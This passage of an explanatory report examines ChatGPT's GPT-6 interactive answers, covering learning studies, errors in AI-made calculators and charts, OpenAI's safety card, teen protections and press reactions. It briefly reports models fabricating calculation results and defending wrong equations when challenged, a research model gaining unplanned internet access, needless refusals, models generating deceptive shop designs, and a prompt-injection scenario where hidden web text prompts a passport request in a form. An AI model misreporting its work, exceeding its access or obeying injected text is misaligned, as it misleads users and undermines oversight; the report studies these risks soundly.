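The most relevant trial tested Learn Your Way, an experimental Google system that turns a textbook chapter into text with built-in questions, slides, narrated video, an audio lesson and an interactive mind map. In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 students aged 15 to 18 to study a chapter on the adolescent brain with either Learn Your Way or an ordinary PDF.

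Students who used Learn Your Way scored an average of 9.2 out of 12 on a test immediately afterwards, compared with 8.2 for the PDF group. On a shorter test three to seven days later, the averages were 4.7 and 4.0 out of 6. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which would be a substantial improvement if schools saw the same effect.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. Heldreth and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, and got p-values of about 0.03. With the more common two-sided test, both p-values would be just above the usual limit of 0.05. The Learn Your Way group also studied for longer, about 31 minutes on average compared with 22 for the PDF group. The researchers found no significant relationship between study time and scores, but with 30 students in each group they could have missed one. Most of the researchers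 work for Google, which made Learn Your Way.

It is also unclear how much the interactive parts contributed. All 30 students in the Learn Your Way group took quizzes as they read, and answering practice questions is a well-established way to remember more, so a PDF with the same quizzes might have worked nearly as well. In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), a companion paper, Google's researchers acknowledge that they don't know which component helped most and say that a more detailed experiment would be costly.

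The comparison with a PDF also leaves out that ChatGPT users can already ask for a simpler explanation or a quiz in plain text. To find out what Intelligent UI adds, a study would have to compare it with a good text conversation.

#### Interactive explanations compared with a chatbot

A few smaller experiments made that comparison. In *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026), eight people got help with mathematical proofs from either an ordinary chatbot or an interactive version. Average quiz scores were 77.5% with the ordinary chatbot and 80.0% with the interactive one, a negligible difference with so few people, but participants clearly preferred the interactive version.

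In *A Comparative Study of Static, Scrollytelling, and Chatbot Visualization Onboarding Techniques* (2026), designers learned about charts from either a chatbot or an interactive tutorial that changed as they scrolled. The two groups' average quiz scores were almost equal, at 4.75 and 4.76.

*Explorable Proofs* (2026) found that readers who could open worked examples for each step of a written proof answered comprehension questions more accurately than readers with a chatbot. On average, the first group opened 10.8 examples, while the chatbot group asked 2.8 questions. Clicking takes much less effort than working out what to ask, especially for someone who is confused. The researchers say the novelty of the interface may also have contributed.

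Interactive explanations may also help people spot mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 participants checked an AI's solutions to math problems. They were significantly better at finding errors with interactive versions than with a long block of text, and a diagram of the reasoning worked best. ChatGPT's interactive answers could have a similar benefit if they show how it reached the result.

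#### Why interaction doesn't always help

Moving a slider doesn't require much thought. A student can drag the temperature of a gas up and down, watch the pressure change and still be unable to explain why. They would probably learn more if they had to predict the pressure first.

*Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) gives some support for this. The researchers divided 92 calculus learners into three groups. One chose explanations for their steps from a menu, another wrote their own and got feedback from an AI, and the third did not explain their steps. All the groups improved, and their test scores afterwards did not differ significantly. But on new problems that lacked enough information to solve, the second group's explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than the third group's.

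Making a subject feel easier doesn't necessarily improve learning either. In *LivePhys* (2026), ten students who used generated physics simulations reported less mental effort and frustration than ten who used textbook problems. The simulations could have explained the physics better, or they could have left the students less to work out, and only a test of what the students had learned could show which. In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (2026), students had a better experience with a text chatbot than with document search but learned about the same amount. A chatbot that also used pictures did well on both measures, but the experiment covered only one biology topic.

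The benefit of interactivity also depends on the subject. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared interactive web explanations with PDFs of the same material. The interactive versions improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. On a fourth topic, language models, scores fell in every group, including people who had no lesson. The fall in that group suggests a problem with the test, or with how people approached it, as well as with the explanation.

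#### Are generated lessons good enough?

A page can work correctly and still teach badly. In *Harnessing Generative UI for Education*, Kovshov, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to make science and mathematics simulations with five levels of increasing difficulty. Automatic checks covered each simulation's appearance and mechanics, and whether a student could solve it. Only 3.5% of the simulations passed every check at the first attempt, and 69.3% passed after ten rounds of corrections.

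Teachers generally liked the simulations that passed Google's review. Twelve US teachers made 36 requests, and Google's own raters considered the results good enough to send back for 33 of them. In a separate test on 40 topics, expert teachers accepted 86% of the simulations they saw. Physics and chemistry simulations did best, and biology simulations were weaker, partly because a topic like the stages of cell division involves more memorising and has fewer quantities to change.

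The researchers haven't yet measured whether students learn from these simulations and are starting a trial in schools. ChatGPT's demonstrations are usually simpler than five-level games, so they should fail less often. But few users will wait through ten rounds of corrections for an answer, and a learner who doesn't know the subject will have trouble noticing errors.

### Do these results apply to ChatGPT?

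People would probably prefer Intelligent UI to text for some questions, but how much they prefer it could differ considerably from the figures above. GPT-6 uses ready-made components and can answer in plain text, so its users should wait less and see fewer unnecessary interfaces than users of the systems in the studies. Its answers may also be less visually impressive than a whole web page that a model designed for one prompt. Text answers have also improved since 2025, when Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o.

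The learning results are harder to apply to ChatGPT. Learn Your Way started with a textbook chapter that experts had chosen, and the researchers told students to study it for at least 20 minutes. ChatGPT users often want a quick answer and may not think of themselves as studying. A chart could help them understand the answer without helping them remember it a week later.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published preference or usage data for Intelligent UI. Its count of weekly users covers all of ChatGPT and doesn't show how many people move a slider or open a tab. Useful measures would include how often people ask ChatGPT to redo an interactive answer as text, and how many turn off "Layout and visuals". Usage data would still have limits, because a user who ignores a calculator may have found the answer in the sentence above it.

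OpenAI could run a much better test than any of these researchers. It could randomly give some users text and others an interactive answer to the same kinds of question, then compare how often each group has to ask again. To measure learning, it could offer both groups a short quiz a week later.

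## Can the calculators and charts in an answer be trusted?

A calculator in a ChatGPT answer is probably fine for splitting a restaurant bill, but anyone using one to plan a pension should check it first. In tests of similar AI-made tools, many looked finished and responded to clicks but gave wrong results. Those tests used models older than GPT-6 and didn't cover Intelligent UI, so its error rate is unknown.

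Suppose ChatGPT makes a savings calculator with a slider for the monthly deposit and a chart of the balance. It could be wrong in four ways:

- Wrong facts: the calculator uses an interest rate of 5%, but the account pays 4%.
- A wrong formula: the rate is right, but the calculator adds the interest incorrectly.
- A control that doesn't work: the user moves the slider and the balance stays the same.
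- A misleading display: the numbers are right, but the chart's vertical axis starts at $150,000, so a small difference between two accounts looks huge.

Most people will notice a slider that doesn't work, but wrong facts are harder to spot, especially in a chart. *DEEPCHART* (2026) tested models on finding figures in long documents, doing calculations with them and charting the results. Charts that looked convincing often contained wrong or invented data.

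A display can also mislead because of a choice the user never sees. In *Vibe Visualizing*, a study by Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), two people asked ChatGPT to chart film budgets and earnings over time. They got almost identical line charts with opposite trends, because one showed the average for each year and the other the total.

### How two savings calculators can differ by $7,000

Someone saves $200 a month for 30 years at 5% interest. If they pay in at the end of each month and the bank compounds monthly (adds interest every month, which then earns interest too), they end up with about $166,450. A simpler calculator might treat the savings as one $2,400 deposit at the end of each year, with yearly compounding, and show about $159,450.

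Both calculators use the same general formula, where P is the deposit, i is the interest rate per period and n is the number of deposits:

```
balance = P × ((1 + i)^n − 1) / i

Monthly:    200 × ((1 + 0.05/12)^360 − 1) / (0.05/12)  ≈ $166,450
Yearly:   2,400 × ((1 + 0.05)^30 − 1) / 0.05           ≈ $159,450
```

In the monthly version, the first deposit earns interest for 359 months, the next for 358, and the last for none. The formula adds up all the deposits and the interest they earn.

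The saver pays in $72,000 either way. About half of the $7,000 difference comes from paying in earlier in the year. The other half comes from monthly compounding, which turns a 5% rate into about 5.12% a year. Other reasonable assumptions give still other results:

| What the calculator assumes | Balance after 30 years |
|---|---|
| $200 at the end of each month, 5% compounded monthly | $166,450 |
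| The same, but paid in at the start of each month | $167,150 |
| $200 at the end of each month, growth of exactly 5% a year | $163,080 |
| $2,400 at the end of each year, 5% compounded yearly | $159,450 |
| The first row in today's money, with 2% inflation | $91,890 |

All five calculators could have the same slider and tidy chart. Inflation makes by far the biggest difference, and a calculator can easily leave it out without making any arithmetic errors.

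Bigger mistakes are sometimes less dangerous because they are easier to notice. A calculator that applied the full 5% every month would show a balance of about $170 billion, which nobody would believe.

GPT-6 should be able to apply any of these formulas correctly, but "$200 a month at 5%" doesn't specify which one to use, so the answer requires a clarifying question or an assumption.

### Do AI-made tools give correct results?

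Models often misread what the user wants to calculate. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models make tools for business questions, such as how a change in advertising would affect sales. Each model got 150 questions. GPT-5 failed to produce a working tool for 20.7% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 17.3% and GPT-4o for 44.7%.

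Of the tools that did work, between 35.5% and 81.9%, depending on the model, got at least one part of the question wrong, such as the goal or a limit the user had set.

One question was how much two kinds of online advertising had to increase to bring sales above $950,000. GPT-5 made a tool with sliders and a coloured grid of predicted sales. The tool gave a maximum of $933,027, which made the target appear out of reach. The researchers' system found increases that would bring predicted sales to $1,253,612. GPT-5's code had based its predictions on weeks the user had excluded, and its search for a solution was too crude. The user would have had to read the code to find either problem.

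In the researchers' system, the model first writes a short specification of the question, including the goal, the data and any limits. Fixed software then builds the tool, much like OpenAI's combination of components and a compiler. The specification lets someone check the model's understanding before the tool is built. Only 52.4% of the specifications were correct at first, and targeted repairs raised that to 80.4%. Ready-made components should therefore make broken buttons rare in ChatGPT, but they can't ensure that the model has understood the question.

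#### Science demonstrations and simulations

Science is harder because the model has to get the subject right as well as the interface. *InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 30 models detailed plans for 150 interactive demonstrations in five subjects, including physics and chemistry. Test scripts used the controls and checked what happened, and an AI judge compared screenshots with the original demonstrations.

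The controls in GPT-5's demonstrations usually responded, and 89.7% of the action sequences for the screenshots succeeded. But the demonstrations passed only 39.5% of the functional tests, and only 16.1% of the demonstrations passed every test. The researchers also inspected 90 demonstrations from three models by hand and found errors of logic or science in 53% and wrong numbers or settings in 48%.

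These results are more than a year old, and today's models should do considerably better. The tests were also strict and occasionally wrong. In a manual check, 87% to 95% of the functional tests worked correctly, depending on the model.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) found confirmed errors in 41% of the runnable engineering simulations from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the faulty ones had a wrong coefficient or wrong conditions at the edge of the simulated area. These simulations are much more complicated than a savings calculator, so the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT's everyday answers.

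Simple tools can also break common-sense rules. *MINIAPPBENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 tasks drawn from real users' requests. One user wanted a simulator of choices over one week, but the model's version ended after five days.

#### Web pages and charts

Web pages made by more recent models work fairly well, though they tend to look better than they work. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 requests. An AI agent used each page, recorded the screen and scored function and appearance separately. On interactive pages written as a single file, all 13 models scored higher for appearance than for function. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.4 for appearance and 87.8 for function, and GPT-5.4 scored 90.0 and 80.9.

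In one reported example, a Super Mario game seemed complete until the agent played it and found that the character couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap. But the scores are rough because the agent agreed with people about which of two pages worked better only 53% of the time, so small differences in score between models mean little.

Charts can hide errors in a similar way. *IChart2Code* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models, including GPT-5.4 mini, could recreate 377 interactive charts. One recreated chart looked almost the same as the original, but the box that popped up over a cell had the wrong content. About 19% of all the recreated charts didn't run. The rest failed 26% of the checks on their data, 41% of those on their initial appearance and 28% of those on their interactions.

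(The researchers describe these last three figures as the share of charts with at least one failure, but they match the average share of failed checks in the main results. The share of charts with some fault is therefore probably higher.)

All four were light or older models, so GPT-6 should do better. According to *RealChart2Code* (2026), stronger models such as GPT-5.1 rarely write code that fails to run. Their usual mistake is to match data to the wrong part of the chart, such as the wrong axis, which is harder to notice than a blank screen.

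### Does a polished answer make people check less?

A chart's appearance may make people trust it more, but the evidence is thin. *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (2022) explains that psychologists have found people tend to trust things more when they are easy to take in visually. People may also see an attractive chart as more professional, even if the decoration adds no accuracy, according to *Trustworthy by Design* (2025).

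Lee and colleagues' study is closer to ordinary ChatGPT use. They gave 20 people with no training in charts three tasks each, which produced 178 charts. The researchers judged 42 of these unusable or less usable, and found 50 axes cut off in a potentially misleading way. Eight participants linked their trust in ChatGPT to how clear the charts looked. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each.

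Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data across all 60 sessions. ChatGPT didn't flag any of the 42 bad charts. However, the study had no comparison group with text answers, which people may check just as rarely.

Experiments with other AI systems suggest that a better interface doesn't necessarily make people better at finding mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned interface for reviewing an AI agent's work made people faster and more confident but no more accurate. Confidence rose most among people who accepted a wrong answer. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that visual explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to tell when to rely on the AI.

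How much people say they trust an AI may also be a poor guide to what they do. Participants in *PaperTrail* (2026) trusted an AI less when they used an interface that linked its claims to evidence, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that earlier research hadn't directly tested whether trust makes people check answers less in everyday chatbot conversations.

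Researchers could get a much better answer by showing one group a wrong result in a paragraph and another group the same result in a calculator, then counting how many people in each group notice the error.

### How can changing an input expose a mistake?

The calculator might do better in that experiment, because it lets people test the result. For example, a user could set the savings calculator to one year. With monthly deposits, the balance is $2,455.77, which includes $55.77 of interest. The version with yearly deposits shows exactly $2,400, because it adds all the money on the last day. A saver who expected some interest would see that something was wrong.

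A paragraph with only the final $159,450 gives no such clue unless the user asks for the one-year figure. This fits the experiment in the previous section, where interactive versions of AI-written math solutions helped people find errors.

This works only if the user has some idea what should happen. In GPT-5's advertising tool, moving the sliders would have seemed to confirm that the target was impossible.

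### Checks a reader can make

The easiest check is to try a case with a known answer. At 0% interest, the savings calculator should show exactly $72,000, though it may show an error because the formula divides by the interest rate. Doubling the deposit should also double the balance.

Both savings calculators can pass these two tests, and only the one-year test tells them apart, so it's worth trying more than one case. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes a bug in a forecasting app that, in one situation, made it report a value close to 0 when the right answer was 1. The developers had compared the app with trusted software, but never in that situation, and found the bug only when they used simulated data with a known answer.

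If a calculator has cut-offs, such as tax bands, a number exactly on one of them is a useful test. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audited the medical calculators in a published benchmark and found more than 20 errors, three of them in thresholds and boundaries. So even a calculator from a reputable source can be wrong, though two independent calculators are unlikely to make the same mistake.

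Users can also ask ChatGPT for the formula and its assumptions: when the deposits go in, how often the bank adds interest, and whether the result allows for inflation. They can then repeat the calculation elsewhere. In Excel, `=FV(5%/12, 360, -200)` gives the monthly result from the example.

Asking "Are you sure this is right?" is less useful. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), researchers challenged an AI agent about the equations in its simulation, and it defended the errors with more sophisticated arguments. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also documents models reporting the results of calculations they never ran.

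In the *IChart2Code* tests, asking Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to criticise and revise its own code reduced the share of working charts from 96% to 86%. All four models produced more working charts when a second AI agent tried each chart in a browser and reported the faults. A user can do much the same by trying the controls and telling ChatGPT exactly what went wrong.

Readers can check a chart by looking at where the axes start, which units it uses and whether it shows totals or averages, then comparing one or two points with the original source. These checks are worth repeating after asking for a change, because *RealChart2Code* found that models often fix the requested part of a chart and break another.

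## What does OpenAI say about the safety of GPT-6 in ChatGPT?

OpenAI says GPT-6 makes ChatGPT safer. On the day of the release, it published a system card (a report on safety tests and safeguards) for the chat versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The tests cover harmful requests, teenagers, users in distress, attacks on the model and factual errors. OpenAI does not appear to have published any tests of the risks of forms and buttons.

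Kanchwala's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* summarises the launch claim as "stronger safety", which is too general to show what improved, since a model can get better at resisting attacks while getting worse at helping someone in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* makes a similar claim about the September versions for Work and Codex. OpenAI says it trained them with methods like those it used for GPT-6 Astra, which it calls the "most intelligent and aligned model in the world".

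OpenAI had two safety problems in the month before the release. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Both problems involved other models, so they don't show how safe Sol and Luna are in Chat.

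### What the system card covers

The October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on harmful requests, images, health and hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact). It also covers jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get the model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, in which someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

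OpenAI has added a section on alignment that was not in its card for the previous chat models. Judging by their titles, the tests check whether a model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and is honest with users when something goes wrong, such as a search tool breaking. This honesty matters in ordinary chats because a model whose search fails could pretend to have found something.

OpenAI also added MentalHealthBench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop this test, which covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. The test is open, so other researchers can run it on GPT-6.

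Many of the other tests also appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for the models that GPT-6 replaced. For the main tests of harmful requests, OpenAI has the new model respond to difficult conversations from real ChatGPT use, mostly ones that earlier models handled badly. The score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI runs these tests without its other safeguards to measure the model alone, and at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use that setting in ChatGPT.

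None of the scores in this table is for GPT-6. They compare the August models with GPT-5.5 Instant, the standard model before them.

| Answers within OpenAI's rules | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
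| Self-harm, long conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Under 18: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Under 18: age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |

OpenAI changes its questions and graders over time and warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. GPT-6 is therefore best judged against the other models in the October card.

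### Users in distress

The August models did worse than their predecessor in long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI tested this with a simulated user that responds to what the model writes, and graded every reply from the model. The share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% with GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a change OpenAI called statistically significant.

OpenAI released the model anyway because an experiment with real users had found no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would investigate why the two results differed. The self-harm result is one of the first to check in the October card, because a return to the June level would be an improvement for people in crisis.

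Failures are much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, estimates how often they happen. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in past conversations with GPT-5.5, then checked the new replies automatically. The share with disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, while the share that broke OpenAI's mental health rules fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, which is still 200,000 replies in every billion.

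OpenAI tests answers to health questions with HealthBench. On the version for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 in August, compared with 44.1 for Luna and 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI deducts points for long answers because they can score higher without being more useful. Interactive answers could also score higher by including extra facts in several tabs, so a fair test of GPT-6 should count hidden tabs as part of the length.

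Both models had improved greatly on medical, legal and financial questions. In August, OpenAI also tested them for hallucinations on other fact-heavy questions and on conversations that users had reported for errors. Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60%, while Luna, the model for free users, cut them by about 30%.

### Teenagers

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since 18 August ChatGPT has automatically placed users in a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version uses the same models with stricter settings and extra controls for parents.

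OpenAI's tests for under-18s use stricter rules than its tests for adults. The August models scored much higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on eating disorders and age-restricted goods, but OpenAI wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences. By a rough calculation, a rise from 63.5% to 80.8% would fail to reach the usual threshold for significance only if the test had fewer than about 50 conversations. Either the test was small or OpenAI meant the statement to cover only some of the results.

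An outside review, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, was much more critical, rating ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teen version. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but after the launch it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where it should have.

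Parents also received no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to theirs. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Adult accounts never switched to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's August scores of about 98% on self-harm for under-18s, but the two tests probably measure different things. OpenAI measures how often answers contain nothing disallowed, while the institute also checks whether ChatGPT points the teenager to help. A kind, harmless reply that doesn't mention a crisis line could pass OpenAI's test but fail the institute's.

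The institute updated its assessment on 7 October, the day the rollout began, so it almost certainly tested older models. A new model could give better crisis referrals, but it wouldn't by itself fix parental alerts or age estimates, which are separate systems. On 30 October, OpenAI announced further protections for teenagers, according to *Safety*, its list of safety news. The institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence.

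### Needless refusals

A model that refused every request would score 100% on all the tests in the table, so high scores are only good if the model still helps people with legitimate requests, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a murder scene.

OpenAI addresses this problem with "safe completions", an approach it introduced with GPT-5. The model gives as much help as it safely can, whereas older models tended to either answer in full or refuse. If asked about overdoses, it might explain the warning signs and emergency treatment but not how to cause one.

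In the October card, OpenAI puts its tests of harmful requests under the heading "Safe Completions", but no heading in that part names a test of needless refusals. HealthBench and MentalHealthBench partly make up for this because they also assess how helpful an answer is, though they don't cover the novelist's case.

### Safeguards against serious misuse

OpenAI handles the risk of mass harm separately from everyday safety. Under its Preparedness Framework, it rates how much a model could help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and how far it could speed up AI research. OpenAI treated both August chat models as "High" for weapons and cyberattacks, one level below "Critical", and as below High for AI research. Lower ratings for GPT-6 would be surprising, as it is a newer generation.

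The August models used the safeguards OpenAI had described in July. The company trains the models to refuse dangerous requests and adds software that scans certain conversations and can block an answer as the model writes it. Other systems look for suspicious patterns across several conversations, since an attacker might split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. OpenAI also listed classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity on sensitive subjects for Sol and Terra, but not for Luna.

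Before the July release, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. It also said its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. Some of that activity will have been harmless, and OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. It lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

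Few people who use ChatGPT for recipes will notice these measures. The measures also don't make ChatGPT better at comforting a frightened teenager, so readers can learn little about the everyday risks above from a High rating with strong safeguards.

### Can a form or a button be unsafe?

An interface can cause harm even if every sentence in it is acceptable. Suppose a teenager with an eating disorder asks for a diet plan of 500 calories a day. A well-trained model should decline and suggest support. But if she asks for a meal planner and its calorie slider goes down to 500, she can set that number herself. If the app recalculates the meals without using the model again, as in the roast example, the model can't decline the request.

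Neither the text nor a screenshot with the slider at 2,000 would show the problem. The same is true of a medicine calculator that works for an adult but gives a dangerous dose when a parent enters a toddler's weight.

Layout also matters, because readers are more likely to miss a crisis line behind a tab labelled "More resources" than one in the second sentence of a reply. Both versions contain the same words and could get the same score.

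OpenAI's headings on harmful content, attacks, health and hallucinations don't mention forms, buttons or layouts. GPT-6 may well have given interactive answers in some test conversations, but it is unclear whether the graders moved any sliders or opened any tabs.

#### Forms that ask for personal data

Forms make it easy to give away more information than necessary. Someone who types "can I afford a $400,000 house?" decides what else to mention, but a calculator with empty boxes for salary, debts, age and postcode makes all four seem necessary, although the postcode may hardly affect the result.

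As with the guest control in the roast planner, it is unclear whether the app sends these numbers to the model. If it does, they become part of the conversation, though someone filling in a box may not think of it as writing a message. OpenAI uses conversations to improve and test its models when users allow it.

Conklin and colleagues' rule of showing only controls that the conversation gives a reason for would also be a good privacy rule. Until OpenAI explains how it handles these values, users can leave out names and account numbers and enter rounded figures, which are accurate enough for most estimates.

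Prompt injection makes forms riskier. If hidden text on a travel insurance website led ChatGPT to ask for a passport number, the request would look odd in a paragraph but normal in a form, between the travel dates and the destination. The attacker would still need a way to get the number out of ChatGPT, such as a link the user clicks.

In OpenAI's July tests of such attacks through search and other tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.0% and Luna 89.7%, so roughly one attack in ten worked. Both models resisted nearly all attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. OpenAI's August card gives a score only for connectors. The search figure is more relevant to Intelligent UI because many interactive answers will use information from the web.

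### Do AI models make deceptive designs?

Deceptive designs, or dark patterns, are interfaces that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Common examples are a pre-ticked box, a false countdown and a "No" button in pale grey. Many of them appear in models' training data, which includes ordinary websites.

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2025), Krauß and colleagues asked 20 people to build part of an online shop with ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4, and to improve it with neutral requests, such as making a sale more likely. All 20 websites contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. GPT-4 gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern.

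*Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (2025) found fewer deceptive designs in a test that didn't instruct models to increase sales. Four families of models, including GPT and Claude, made 312 parts of shopping websites, such as search boxes and product reviews. More than a third contained at least one deceptive design. Most of these designs hid important information, limited what users could do or created a sense of urgency. Deceptive designs were more common in parts that affected the company's interests.

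Both studies used very old models, and both involved shops. Asking ChatGPT to split a bill involves no seller, so there is less reason to expect the model to copy a seller's tricks. Asking it to compare hotels or phone contracts is much closer to the shop settings in the studies.

OpenAI's component library should prevent some of these designs. If the library has no countdown timer, GPT-6 can't add one, and a shared button style can stop the model from making "No" harder to read. But a library can't stop the model from preselecting the most expensive option or putting the cancellation terms behind a tab, because tabs and preselected options also have good uses.

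Steering can happen without any intention to deceive. If someone asks which of three hotels to book, GPT-6 has to put one first, and a large picture with a button will attract more clicks than a line of text below it. OpenAI could measure this by giving the model the same three hotels many times in different orders and counting how often each one gets the most prominent place.

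## How did the press, users and publishers respond?

Most of the first articles about Intelligent UI repeated OpenAI's announcement. Journalists who later tried the feature liked its games, a bill splitter and a trip planner, but one journalist also got a coffee timer that never ran and a journal that ChatGPT didn't save. Before the launch, some users had asked for interactive answers, and others for a way to stop ChatGPT from changing the format of their text. One newsletter publisher fears that readers who get a working tool inside an answer will have no reason to visit the websites that supplied the information.

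### Launch coverage

Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported on 8 October that the new model could build more visual responses. Tom's Guide opened its news story that day with the common frustration that, even after a useful answer, people have to work out which parts apply to them and then ask another question. That frustration is a good reason to offer a calculator, but it is little evidence of whether ChatGPT makes good ones.

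Wheatley was slightly more critical in SiliconANGLE. He wrote that the feature wasn't entirely original and compared it with the one Google launched with Gemini 3, although he thought OpenAI's version was more colourful and used more graphics. He also suggested that it might make ChatGPT more accessible and widen its appeal, a point OpenAI's product manager hadn't made at the briefing. The examples he described were OpenAI's own demonstrations.

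The launch was quickly covered in languages other than English. *Színesebb-szagosabb lett a ChatGPT* (roughly, "ChatGPT has become flashier"), from the Hungarian technology site HWSW, follows OpenAI's blog post. Articles like this show that the launch got attention, but they add little evidence about the feature because they rely on the same announcement.

In Italy, Metropolitan Magazine asked in a headline whether the feature was necessary ("era necessario?"). According to *Con Intelligent UI le risposte di ChatGPT diventano ancora più interattive* (2026), a summary by the aggregator Zazoom that includes the article's opening lines, the line between essential and unnecessary technology is thin and very subjective, so a feature can be useful to some people and not others.

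The doubt is mild, since the same opening lines praise OpenAI for always being at the forefront and describe ChatGPT's answers as more immediate and precise. The headline's question is still reasonable, because ChatGPT could already split a bill or plan a holiday in text. The answer depends on how often people need to change something in a response after they get it.

### What happened when journalists tried it?

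Pathak (2026) reported mixed results in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, published on Android Authority on 2 November. He wanted to know whether the feature could replace some of the small apps on his phone. He normally prefers Claude, which he has used to build a dashboard for his shares and a budgeting tool that he keeps adjusting.

ChatGPT made a working bill splitter in a couple of seconds. It let him add a tip, choose the number of people and divide the bill unevenly. He wasn't sure who needed it, though, because Apple's Siri can already work from a photo of the bill and let each person pay for what they had.

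ChatGPT also did well at planning a three-day food trip to Goa, India. It produced three tabs and asked which areas he wanted to visit and what he wanted to do. It used his answers to refine the plan, which had a timetable for each day, suggestions for what to order and checkboxes. It then offered a budgeting tool for two people, which he found very useful.

His Formula 1 app looked good but was incomplete. It showed the next race, some news and the top three drivers, so he had to go to the official website for the full schedule and the rest of the standings. According to a note in small text, the app wouldn't update itself, so he would have to run the prompt again the following week.

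The coffee app was the clearest failure. Pathak wanted help with brewing unusual beans, and ChatGPT offered a "brewing companion" with presets, adjustable variables, a timer and a journal for tasting notes. The timer didn't work, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the whole app, and the journal kept his notes only for the current session. He still liked the visual calculator and the recipe steps, and could imagine asking for a one-off guide to a particular coffee.

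Pathak concluded that "Interactive Answers" would be a more realistic name for Intelligent UI. He found the feature good at organising dense information, mostly with tabs, tables and questions, but not close to replacing apps, which people rely on to remember things. He also wanted a single place to find all his mini apps again.

What he typed in the journal didn't last beyond the session, which partly answers the question of what happens to an interactive element's state. OpenAI offers Pages and Sites for things people want to keep, but someone who accepts ChatGPT's offer of a journal could reasonably expect it to keep their entries.

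#### Snake, Tetris and a haunted maze

ChatGPT did better with games. Becca Caddy asked it for five classic games and then a stranger version of each for her TechRadar article *ChatGPT can now create games you can play right inside a conversation*, published on 21 October.

All five originals worked on the first attempt. Snake had responsive controls and a speed slider. Tetris, which Caddy had expected to be full of bugs, played smoothly. Space Invaders looked and played much like the original. Pong had three difficulty levels, and ChatGPT called its Pac-Man "Maze Muncher".

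The new versions had a few problems:

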